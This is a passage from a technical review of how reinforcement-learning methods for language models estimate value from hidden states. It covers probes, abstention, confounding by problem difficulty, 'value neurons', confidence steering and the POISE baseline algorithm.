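Those experiments use value estimates to decide when a model should stop generating a response. Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer network with roughly 10,000 parameters to predict the final reward from the final-layer hidden state at every token. Generation stops as soon as the estimated value falls below a threshold. They tested the method with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They compared it with methods that decide whether to stop from the prompt alone or at one fixed position, using a similar probe, the model's own yes-or-no assessment, or a fine-tuned version of the model.

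The table gives the accuracy of the remaining answers on OlympiadBench when each method gave up on 90% of the problems.

| Model | No abstention | Best method using the prompt | Best method at token 100 | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, where the models answer 87% and 88% of problems correctly, the probe raised accuracy to 92% when it stopped 10% of the responses. It also worked for a different kind of reward, in a test on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The probe had to stop 30% of the responses for all the remaining ones to be non-toxic, while the strongest alternative had to stop 60%.

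The gap in the table overstates how well the probe predicts reward from a partial trace. The remaining responses passed the threshold at every token, including the last ones, where the answer is already written, whereas the fixed-position methods used only the first 100 tokens.

The exact values of the estimates also matter less for deciding when to stop than for a baseline. Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to stop a chosen share of responses, so only the order of the estimates matters. They confirmed that replacing every estimate v with v² leaves accuracy unchanged. It would change a baseline of 0.5 to 0.25. Their estimates were somewhat miscalibrated in every setting, and they had to correct them before comparing expected rewards. Training the probe took 10 to 40 hours, which is acceptable for a fixed model but too slow to repeat after every policy update.

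*Internal Value Functions* (NeurIPS 2025) also estimates from hidden states how likely a partial trace is to reach the correct answer. It reports that these estimates guide the use of extra computation at answer time at least as well as process reward models, which score reasoning steps separately, and that they require much less computation themselves. The comparison is based on final results, so it doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the true values.

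Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a probe's accuracy changes as the model nears such an answer. They divided each response into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, had another model judge whether that answer was correct, and trained a probe to predict this from earlier points in the chunk. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at the 95% mark.

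About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a rule that always predicts success would be about as accurate as the probe at its peak. The probe is still informative, because at the end of a chunk it scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 84% of the time. But it predicts whether the next intermediate answer is correct, and the model may later revise that answer, so the probe doesn't measure value in the sense used here.

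A probe trained on MATH still ranked answers to the harder AIME problems fairly well, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME. However, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.28 on average. A probe can therefore rank answers usefully on unfamiliar problems even when its predictions are too far off overall to serve as a baseline for reinforcement learning.

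### Recognizing an easy prompt

All of these tests pool responses to different problems, which makes a probe's score hard to interpret. A probe can score well by detecting that a problem is easy, without any information about how the current attempt is going. That is enough to estimate the prompt's value, but on partial traces such a probe provides little more than a group average.

Bulut makes the objection precise for AUROC, the usual score in this literature. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level. Each such pair comes either from one problem or from two. If w is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

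AUROC = w × AUROC within problems + (1 − w) × AUROC between problems

A predictor that uses only the prompt gives all responses to a problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. With one response per problem, w is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no within-problem comparisons. Sampling several responses per problem raises w only slightly. With 128 problems and 8 responses each, fewer than 1% of pairs come from the same problem.

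To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, Bulut scored each of 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, using the success rate of the other responses to the same problem. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other response. Published probes of hidden states reach AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Their performance could therefore come largely from difficulty, although this comparison alone doesn't prove it.

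Problem difficulty could explain some of the strong results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the hidden state of the first reasoning step, almost as high as the 0.800 from the full trace. The paper concludes that the model "knows" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed, but a probe that detects hard problems would produce the same pattern. The test also had only 89 examples, and the 95% interval for the first-step AUROC runs from 0.634 to 0.840.

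Problem difficulty may also partly explain the abstention results. When Davidov and colleagues' method stopped 60% to 80% of responses, it stopped them after 16 to 34 tokens on average, when most solutions have barely begun. The probe also transferred well between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, as a general measure of difficulty would. It outperformed probes that read only the prompt, which is evidence that it uses more than difficulty. But it reads the hidden states many times, which could also give it a better estimate of difficulty than a single reading.

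Kirin tested directly whether hidden states add information beyond a measure of difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. On 1,164 synthetic logic questions, a hidden-state probe on the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer reached an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about the question, such as its length and proof depth, reached 0.681. Combining the probe with the baseline gave 0.734. The interval for this gain of 0.053 over the baseline runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so hidden states may add information beyond difficulty, but the test doesn't establish that they do.

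### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The cleanest test compares correct and wrong responses to the same prompt, which holds difficulty fixed. Bulut sampled 256 responses to each of 128 MATH problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on hidden states from the first four tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. When Bulut compared responses only within the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong responses, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.496. The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance level at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

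The probe had trained on pooled data, so it may have learned difficulty because that was the easiest signal to use. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the differences. The new probe reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each of the 22 problems found a clear signal in only three, and the model rarely failed on those three. On two of them, the failed responses were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning.

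There may have been little to find so early in the response, so these results don't show that hidden states lack information about value. Even a perfect estimator of value has a limited AUROC. In the running example, the values after the first step are 0.75 and 0.25, and a perfect estimator would have an AUROC of 0.75 within the problem. If the first step moved the value only to 0.55 or 0.45, its AUROC would be 0.55, about what Bulut's second probe achieved. After four tokens, most responses to a problem probably have nearly the same value. Distinguishing a poor probe from an uninformative position requires Monte Carlo reference values for the traces, which this test lacked.

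Kirin's results are more favourable when comparing responses to the same question. In 73 pairs, each containing one correct and one wrong response to the same logic question, the probe scored the correct response higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Across all 237 available pairs, the figure was 71%. It was only 53% on GSM8K and 57% with a second version of the model, neither distinguishable from chance.

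The signal on the logic task also seems narrow. In most pairs, the wrong response stated its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it may mainly detect responses that are heading for a hasty answer. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so hidden states had no measurable advantage over word frequencies on this task. This doesn't count against the probe's accuracy, since value depends only on the model and the text so far.

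Reading more of the response doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* includes a within-problem analysis of full traces. Bulut notes that the average scores of correct and wrong responses in this analysis sometimes differed by as little as 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54.

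*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used fresh continuations to separate kinds of failure that all have a final reward of 0. In one kind, called a capability gap, the probe gave a success probability of at least 0.5 to 80% of the wrong responses from an 8-billion-parameter model and 72% of those from a 4-billion-parameter model. Credit assignment depends on finding the step where a response fails, but no single probe located that step better than a rule based on length.

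Methods that choose between candidate steps provide indirect evidence that a probe on hidden states can do better when trained on a different label. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on a frozen model's internal states to judge whether each reasoning step is credible, and used it to select among several sampled versions of a step. Since the versions continue the same problem, recognizing its difficulty doesn't help choose between them. But a step can be correct and still leave the model unlikely to finish the problem, so these judgements cannot replace an estimate of value.

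## How few hidden-state coordinates carry the value signal

The probes described so far read the whole hidden state, which has several thousand coordinates. Xu and colleagues found that a probe can predict the final reward from fewer than 1% of them. They call this small subset value neurons, after brain cells that represent how much an animal values something. They also present early evidence that the model's reasoning may depend on these neurons.

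### The pruning test

The test starts with a trained value probe, a network with one hidden layer that learned from temporal-difference errors. Every coordinate of the language model's hidden state feeds into every unit of the probe's hidden layer, each through its own weight. For each coordinate j, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of these weights:

score_j = Σ_k |w_kj|

They rank the coordinates by this score, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and test the pruned probe on held-out problems. They repeat this, removing more coordinates each time. They use AUC (also called AUROC) to measure how well the probe separates prompts the model goes on to answer correctly from prompts it gets wrong.

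Xu and colleagues ran the test on layers 2 to 4 of Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model already trained by reinforcement learning. On both GSM8K and MATH500 (500 competition-style problems), the AUC did not fall significantly even when they removed more than 99% of the coordinates. The model's hidden state has 5,120 coordinates, so about 50 were enough. They found the same pattern in three other models and on science questions, coding and instruction following.

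The signal left after pruning is modest, however. In one test, a probe trained on MATH500 predicted from the prompt alone whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would solve GSM8K problems, with an AUC of 0.692. Question length alone gave 0.661, and a linear method that reads every coordinate gave 0.641. Much of what the value neurons encode about a prompt could therefore be a rough measure of difficulty. At the last token of the response, the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8 for four models, but the answer is already written by then. These tests cover only the start and end of a response, so they don't show that 1% of coordinates can track value in between, where the estimate has to reflect whether the latest step helped.

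Removing most of a probe's inputs can shift all its outputs up or down without changing the AUC, so a pruned probe would need refitting before it could serve as a baseline.

Xu and colleagues explain why a few coordinates could be enough in principle. If the reward R is 0 or 1, the best prediction from a hidden state h is

P(R = 1 | h) = σ(log [p(h | R = 1) / p(h | R = 0)] + log [P(R = 1) / P(R = 0)])

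where σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. Everything relevant in h is contained in one number, the first logarithm. But computing that number may require every coordinate, just as a linear probe produces a single output from thousands of inputs. To explain why the signal might sit in a few coordinates, they turn to the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that networks give dedicated space to features that are common and important. Redundancy would also explain the result. If many coordinates carry the same signal, a few of them will be enough, although the signal isn't confined to them. Training a new probe on the discarded 99% would distinguish these explanations.

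The result matters for training mainly because smaller probes need less data. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a linear probe on 41 coordinates needs about 1,000 independent labels to reach the precision that a probe on 4,096 coordinates would reach with 100,000. This reduction requires knowing in advance which coordinates to read.

### Overlap between datasets and models

The chosen coordinates are partly stable across datasets and related models. In one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model, probes trained on GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC, a set of science questions, selected many of the same coordinates. Xu and colleagues also compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 1% of coordinates, the overlap was between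 0.24 and 0.29 for each pair of models, compared with 0.005 by chance, so any two of the models share roughly 14 to 16 of their top 36 coordinates, when chance would give less than one.

The signal the probe detects was therefore present to some degree before reinforcement learning began. Some, but fewer than half, of the top 1% of coordinates at the start of a training run would still be in the top 1% at the end. Some of that change may come from the probes rather than the models, since two probes trained on different rollouts of the same model could also pick out different coordinates. Xu and colleagues name this as an unresolved problem.

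### Coordinates that predict changes in value

Xu and colleagues also looked for coordinates that record changes in value. They called these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. To find them, they used their second probe, which predicts the change in value over a paragraph from the average of the paragraph's hidden states. They trained it on changes estimated from continuations sampled at the paragraph boundaries, then ranked the coordinates by the probe's weights, as before.

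Small measured changes are mostly noise. With 16 continuations at each boundary, for example, sampling alone gives the difference a standard deviation of up to 0.18. When changes smaller than 0.3 were excluded, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.28, averaged over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. It was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.19 with a threshold of 0.4. These correlations are weak, though individual layers may do better than the average. A training algorithm also has to assign credit to the many steps that change value only a little, which the threshold excludes.

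Using the probe during generation would require changing its inputs. Xu and colleagues rescale each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation over the whole response before averaging, so the input for an early paragraph depends on text the model writes later. A baseline computed from these inputs could bias the gradient.

In plots of single responses, coordinate 1517 of layer 5 behaves as a value signal should. In one, it rises sharply when the model reaches a key intermediate result on a problem the model had seemed likely to fail. In another, it dips when the model makes a mistake on a problem the model had seemed likely to solve. These are selected examples, but the coordinate also ranked among the top 50 in its layer on a second dataset.

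Using the probe to choose between reasoning steps gives better evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a search guided by a dopamine probe trained on MATH500 reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for both ordinary generation and a random version of the search, and 92.8% for a process reward model derived from token probabilities. Problem difficulty can't explain this gain, so the probe must carry some information about the steps themselves.

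### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model depends on its value neurons, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1%, about 36 of 3,584 coordinates, in a single layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo. They then measured accuracy on MATH500, where the intact model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen in four other ways: at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the MLP's output weights, and by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

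| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly needs some of the value neurons, but not necessarily because they carry value. Wanda selects coordinates without using reward, yet removing the ones it selects in layer 3 lowers the model's score by 27 points. The fall to 1.2% in layer 5 also seems too large to come from the loss of a value estimate alone, since a model without one should still solve the problems it can work straight through.

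Removing the coordinates with the largest weights in a next-token probe has no measurable effect, although the model's whole task is to predict the next token. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which coordinates the model uses, even for a quantity it certainly computes.

Xu and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall to try to show that the damage is specific to reward, but general damage to the model could produce the same contrast. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. Reasoning requires much longer responses, which give small errors more chances to ruin the answer. If the damage added a 0.14% chance of a fatal error at every token, it would halve the number of correct answers over 500 tokens, which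 is about what happened on MATH500. A five-token factual answer would lose less than 1% of its accuracy.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the value neurons overlap with coordinates whose activations are extremely large, a possibility Xu and colleagues raise themselves. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that zeroing a few such activations in LLaMA2 models ruined their performance, while setting them to their average values did no harm. They act as constants that later computation relies on, and their small variations from text to text don't matter. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing them badly harmed some models and barely affected others.

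Xu and colleagues checked this in layer 2, where zeroing the massive activations left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered it to 65.8%, while zeroing value neurons lowered it to 37.0%. This is good evidence that massive activations don't explain the result in layer 2. However, massive activations typically emerge only after the first few layers, and removing value neurons did more damage in layers 3 to 5. The coordinates chosen by the next-token probe hardly overlapped with the value neurons, which is evidence that probes of this design don't all simply select large coordinates. A more direct test would set the value neurons to their averages instead of zero. This would remove the information about value, which lies in how the coordinates vary, and preserve any constant that the model needs.

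Even a drop in accuracy under that test wouldn't be conclusive, because the value signal might survive elsewhere in the hidden state. Jiang (2026) showed this in *Refit the Probe*, using small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Removing the direction that a probe used reduced one group of models' accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe fitted afterwards recovered the nesting depth as well as before, so the removal had damaged the computation without erasing the information. Jiang recommends removing further directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this procedure reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while the random removals reduced it by under 3%, so those models did depend on the information. Linear probes can't detect every form in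 which a model might store a quantity, but the same procedure would be a much stronger test of value neurons.

Xu and colleagues also report that removing value neurons disrupts a dopamine neuron in a later layer, which they take as a sign of a connected reward system. Here they zeroed 20% of a layer's coordinates, far more than the 1% they call value neurons elsewhere. If this badly damages the model, many later coordinates will behave differently. They call all of these interventions preliminary.

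### Steering the model's confidence

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a signal by strengthening or weakening it and observing what the model does. In this method, called steering, they find a direction in the hidden states that separates two conditions, then add a multiple of it while the model generates text. Steering avoids some of the damage that deleting coordinates causes.

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) built such a direction for Qwen3-8B from artificial conversations in which the model guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each guess. The direction is the average hidden state after the model satisfied the rule minus the average before. On competition mathematics, steering toward high value made the model backtrack less and rate its partial solutions as more likely to succeed, while steering toward low value had the opposite effects. *Sparse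 Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported signals resembling reward predictions inside Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement learning problems given in its prompt.

A position on the value axis can change without any change in the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", which raised the word's position on the axis. When asked to use the preferred word in function and variable names, these models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they do when steered toward high value. These names don't affect whether a program works, so the axis measures something closer to confidence than to expected reward.

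Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These models often repeat the same answer several times before they stop. The researchers had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then found the direction in its hidden states that separated high from low ratings. Adding this direction right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be one that begins a reconsideration, such as "Wait", by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When the researchers kept adding the direction for the rest of the response, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

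*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an even larger effect in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. Part of this effect follows from the method, because the steering direction came from comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in declining.

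Together, these experiments are good evidence that later layers respond to a confidence signal. They provide less evidence about how much its natural variation affects behaviour. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with whether the model stopped at an answer, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59. Confidence in an answer also differs from value, which stays high after a wrong answer if the model is about to correct it.

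## Predicting a prompt's value from a second response (POISE)

A prompt-level baseline requires little more than the problem's difficulty, which is the signal that probes detect most reliably. Choi and colleagues built a training algorithm on this signal, called Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE). It replaces the critic or the group average with a linear probe and samples only two responses per prompt from the policy. The probe computes the baseline for each response from the hidden states of the other.

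### One training step

At each step, the policy writes two independent responses to every prompt in the batch, and a scoring program gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. The training program then runs the finished texts through the model to compute the probability of every token, which the policy update requires anyway. During this pass, it also stores the hidden states of one layer near the middle of the model.

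For each response, the program builds a list of numbers, φ, from three parts. The first is the average of the hidden states at the last 10 tokens of the prompt, and the second is the same average for the last 10 tokens of the model's reasoning. The third is a set of statistics on token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and so how unsure it is. For Qwen3-4B, the first version of the paper used two averages of 2,560 numbers each and three entropy statistics, for a total of 5,123 numbers.

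The probe is the linear formula v̂(φ) = w · φ + c, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. For two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂, the advantages are

A₁ = r₁ − v̂(φ₂) and A₂ = r₂ − v̂(φ₁)

Suppose response 1 is correct and response 2 is wrong, and the probe outputs 0.60 from the first and 0.45 from the second. The advantage is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for response 1 and 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 for response 2. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, and the policy update uses PPO's clipped objective.

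If both responses had been correct, a group average would have given both an advantage of zero. With the same probe outputs, POISE gives them +0.55 and +0.40. Unlike DAPO, it therefore doesn't need to discard prompts on which every response gets the same reward. On a prompt that the model almost always solves, the baseline should be close to 1 and the advantages close to zero.

After computing the advantages, the program creates two new training examples for the probe. The features of each response get the reward of the other response as their label, so the example above produces (φ₁, 0) and (φ₂, 1). The program combines these with examples from recent steps, which it keeps in a buffer, and refits the probe by ridge regression. This is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

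minimize Σ (w · φ + c − r̃)² + α‖w‖²

Here r̃ is the label and α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has an exact formula, so refitting takes little time. Without a penalty or similar constraint, regression could match every noisy label exactly, because the buffer holds 4,096 examples and the probe has 5,123 inputs. In some tests on fixed data, Choi and colleagues also compressed the prompt states to 32 numbers and the reasoning states to 256. By the earlier rule of thumb, label noise gives a probe of that size a typical error of about 0.13 when it is trained on 4,096 independent labels and success rates are near 0.5.

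With 512 prompts per step, the buffer covers four steps. A longer buffer would reduce label noise but keep more examples from an outdated policy. The buffer starts empty. In the first version's run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the estimates dropped early before recovering, probably because the probe had little data and the policy was changing quickly. The latest version adds a 16-step warm-up phase to give the buffer time to fill. It also uses three probes for different domains when it trains on a mixture of tasks.

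Choi and colleagues use few responses per prompt because, for a fixed total number of responses and a given baseline, spreading the responses over more prompts never makes the update noisier. By that argument, one response per prompt would be best, but the swap requires two.

### Why a response cannot supply its own baseline

Sampling one response and predicting the baseline from its own hidden states would be simpler, but it could stop the policy from learning. By the end of the reasoning, these states often indicate whether the answer is correct, so the probe could predict the reward very well. If it predicted the reward exactly, the baseline would be 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one, and the advantage would always be zero.

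A less accurate probe causes a milder version of the same problem. Let b(y) be a baseline that depends on the response y being scored. The average update is then

E[(R(y) − b(y)) ∇ log π(y | x)] = ∇E[R(y)] − ∇E[b(y)]

where x is the prompt and the gradients describe how each average changes when the policy moves probability from some responses to others. With a baseline that is the same for every response, the second term is zero. Otherwise the policy learns to increase the margin by which its responses exceed the probe's prediction, which is a different goal from increasing reward. If the probe associates uncertain-looking text with failure, for example, such text gets a lower baseline, and the update favours it more than its actual rewards justify.

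Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that a baseline avoids this bias if, given the prompt, it is independent of the response being scored. It may still depend on other responses to the same prompt. GRPO's group average violates this condition because it includes the response's own reward, but as described earlier, this only rescales the average update. A probe can depend on the response in more complicated ways, so its bias may not be as harmless.

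In the running example, a single weight controls the choice of first step, and the true gradient for that weight is 0.125. The table gives the average and variance of the gradient estimate from one response under different baselines.

| Baseline | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| The response's own reward | 0 | 0 |
| Value after the response's own first step | 0 | 0.047 |
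| Value after the other response's first step | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| The other response's reward | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| True value of the prompt | 0.125 | 0.047 |

In the third row, the baseline is 0.75 after a good step and 0.25 after an error. Both values are exactly right, but the policy never learns to prefer the good step, because subtracting the baseline removes the difference in expected reward between the two steps. When the baseline comes from the other response, the estimate is correct on average again. Its variance is a little higher than with the prompt's true value because the other response's first step is random.

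POISE uses a probe because the other response's reward, a single 0 or 1, is too noisy to be a good baseline. Subtracting that reward would be simpler and also unbiased, but the fifth row shows that it doesn't reduce the variance in this example.

Swapping the labels also reduces noise. Because the probe trains on the other response's reward, it learns to predict how often the model solves the prompt. If it trained on each response's own reward, it would learn to recognize successful attempts, and its baseline for the other response would be close to 0 or 1.

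The baselines need to be swapped as well as the labels. Suppose half of all prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the probe can tell only whether the response it reads is correct. A correct response probably comes from an easy prompt, so the probe's best estimate of the other response's reward is 0.82. After a wrong response, it is 0.18. If each response used its own estimate as a baseline, a correct response would get an advantage of +0.18 and a wrong one −0.18. The average update would keep its direction but shrink to 36% of its proper size.

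POISE computes the baselines with probe weights fitted at earlier steps and adds the new examples afterwards. The label for φ₂ is r₁, and the baseline for response 1 is computed from φ₂, so refitting the probe first could let r₁ influence its own baseline through the probe's weights.

The swap does not make the full training update unbiased. Han and Hu show that when an algorithm clips the probability ratios between the new and old policy, even adding a constant to every reward can change the average update. POISE uses clipping, as do PPO, GRPO and DAPO, so its baseline leaves the average update exactly unchanged only when clipping has no effect.

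### The effect of the swap on training

Choi and colleagues tested these choices by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with several versions of the algorithm. All versions generated the same total number of responses per update. The score is average accuracy on seven sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Version | Responses per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
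| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| All features, baseline from the same response | 1 | 40.7% |
| Prompt states only | 1 | 47.5% |
| Full POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

The version without the swap improved on the original model but finished 9.4 points behind full POISE. Using one response per prompt let it cover twice as many prompts in each update, which should have helped, so the gap is good evidence that the bias hurts performance. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two swaps, because with a single response the only available label is that response's own reward.

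The version that reads only the prompt scored 6.8 points higher than the one without the swap, although it had much less information. Its baseline is valid without a second response because the prompt is fixed before the model writes anything. This makes it the better choice for a developer who can generate only one response per prompt, even though its predictions are less accurate.

Full POISE gained another 2.6 points by adding information from the responses. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison changes both the features and the number of responses. The prompt-only version again had the advantage of covering more prompts, so the result suggests that the information in the second response outweighed the loss of prompt variety.

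### The features that predict value

One pass over the prompt may not reveal how hard the problem is. A response can provide more evidence because it records an attempt by the same model, including the difficulties it met. A perfect predictor would not need the response, since the prompt's value depends only on the prompt and the model.

To measure how much each feature contributes, Choi and colleagues fitted probes to a fixed Qwen3-4B model and tested them on new prompts. They used the average reward of eight responses as the reference value for each prompt. They report mean absolute error and the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and references lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

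| Only feature | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the end of reasoning | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Response length | 0.251 | 0.494 |

The probe was most accurate when it combined all the features except length. In a related test with the same layer and averaging window, the full probe had an error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834. The reasoning states alone therefore account for most of the accuracy. Mean entropy is nearly as good, although it is a single number that any training program can calculate from the token probabilities without reading hidden states. Response length predicts value less well, so the probe is not simply detecting that the model writes more on hard problems.

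Choi and colleagues also trained policies with different feature sets, using two responses and the swap each time. Average accuracy across the seven benchmarks was 46.3% with entropy alone, 48.7% with reasoning states alone, and 50.1% with the full set. The full set's lead over reasoning states is less certain than these averages suggest, because it scored 3.1 to 4.5 points higher on three benchmarks, slightly lower on three others, and the same on the last.

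Entropy alone also did worse in training than prompt states alone, which reached 47.5%, even though entropy predicts value much better. The prompt-only version had twice as many prompts per update, so better value prediction may not have made up for the smaller variety of prompts. This result weakens the case for a second response if only its entropy is used.

The size of the averaging window makes little difference. For Qwen3-4B, the error was 0.127 with the last 5 tokens and 0.124 with the last 10 or 15. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 0.134 with all three windows.

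More complicated probes did not help much either. Choi and colleagues compared the linear probe with seven neural networks with one to nine hidden layers. The best network, with three layers of 1,024 units, had a lower error than the linear probe (0.117 against 0.124) but also a lower correlation (0.801 against 0.834). None of the networks matched the linear probe's correlation, and one with a single hidden layer had an error of 0.154.

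Choi and colleagues prefer the linear probe partly because they consider correlation important for stable advantages. Correlation alone is a poor guide to a baseline's quality, however. If a probe overestimated every value by 0.3, its correlation would not change, but the advantages would become noisier. For a prompt with value V and a baseline b that is independent of the response being scored,

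E[(r − b)²] = V(1 − V) + E[(b − V)²]

so the noise that a poor baseline adds to the advantage is its mean squared error. Neither correlation nor mean absolute error measures this exactly. The stronger argument for the linear probe is practical, since the networks gain at most 0.007 in error and take longer to refit at every step.

### Held-out accuracy compared with a critic

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a trained critic on all 20 pairs of four language models and five datasets. DAPO-Math and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems, AceCoder contains programming tasks, ToolDial tests the use of software tools, and IF-RLVR tests whether a response follows precise instructions. The table gives the critic's MAE first and the probe's second.

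| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 0.262 / 0.141 | 0.127 / 0.123 | 0.300 / 0.191 | 0.241 / 0.206 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.393 / 0.231 | 0.251 / 0.151 | 0.270 / 0.164 | 0.219 / 0.166 |
| AceCoder | 0.499 / 0.234 | 0.135 / 0.196 | 0.229 / 0.173 | 0.222 / 0.233 |
| ToolDial | 0.303 / 0.188 | 0.201 / 0.122 | 0.194 / 0.153 | 0.191 / 0.179 |
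| IF-RLVR | 0.350 / 0.195 | 0.101 / 0.171 | 0.155 / 0.191 | 0.281 / 0.190 |

The probe had the lower error in 16 of the 20 pairs and the higher correlation in 18. Its error averaged 0.180 across all pairs, compared with 0.246 for the critic. The four pairs in which the critic had the lower error all involve programming or instruction following. The results with GPT-OSS-120B are encouraging because a full-sized critic for a model with about 120 billion parameters would need especially large amounts of compute.

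The probe had more information, though, because it used a complete response as well as the prompt, while the critic used only the prompt. In the feature tests, a probe using only prompt states had an error of 0.234 and a correlation of 0.569 on Qwen3-4B, while the critic's figures on DAPO-Math were 0.262 and 0.676. This comparison is approximate because the full probe's scores differ between the two experiments, but it suggests that the probe would have little or no advantage if both methods used the same information.

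The critic also had little data. It started from the policy's weights, and for the three smaller models, the researchers trained all of these weights on only 4,096 examples, as many as a reinforcement learning run with 1,024 responses per step produces in four steps. On AceCoder with Qwen3-4B, the critic's average error was 0.499 and its correlation was 0.056. Always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of at most 0.5 on any dataset, so this critic had learned almost nothing useful. For GPT-OSS-120B, memory limits meant the researchers could train only a small set of added weights.

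These conditions match the probe's in POISE, which has a buffer of the same size and uses a second response. They are less like those of a PPO critic, which keeps learning throughout a run and can use the response so far. In the first version of the paper, a critic trained on rollouts accumulated during reinforcement learning was sometimes slightly more accurate than the probe. The 20 pairs therefore show that a probe learns much faster than a critic from a small sample, but they are weaker evidence of how the two compare after a long run.

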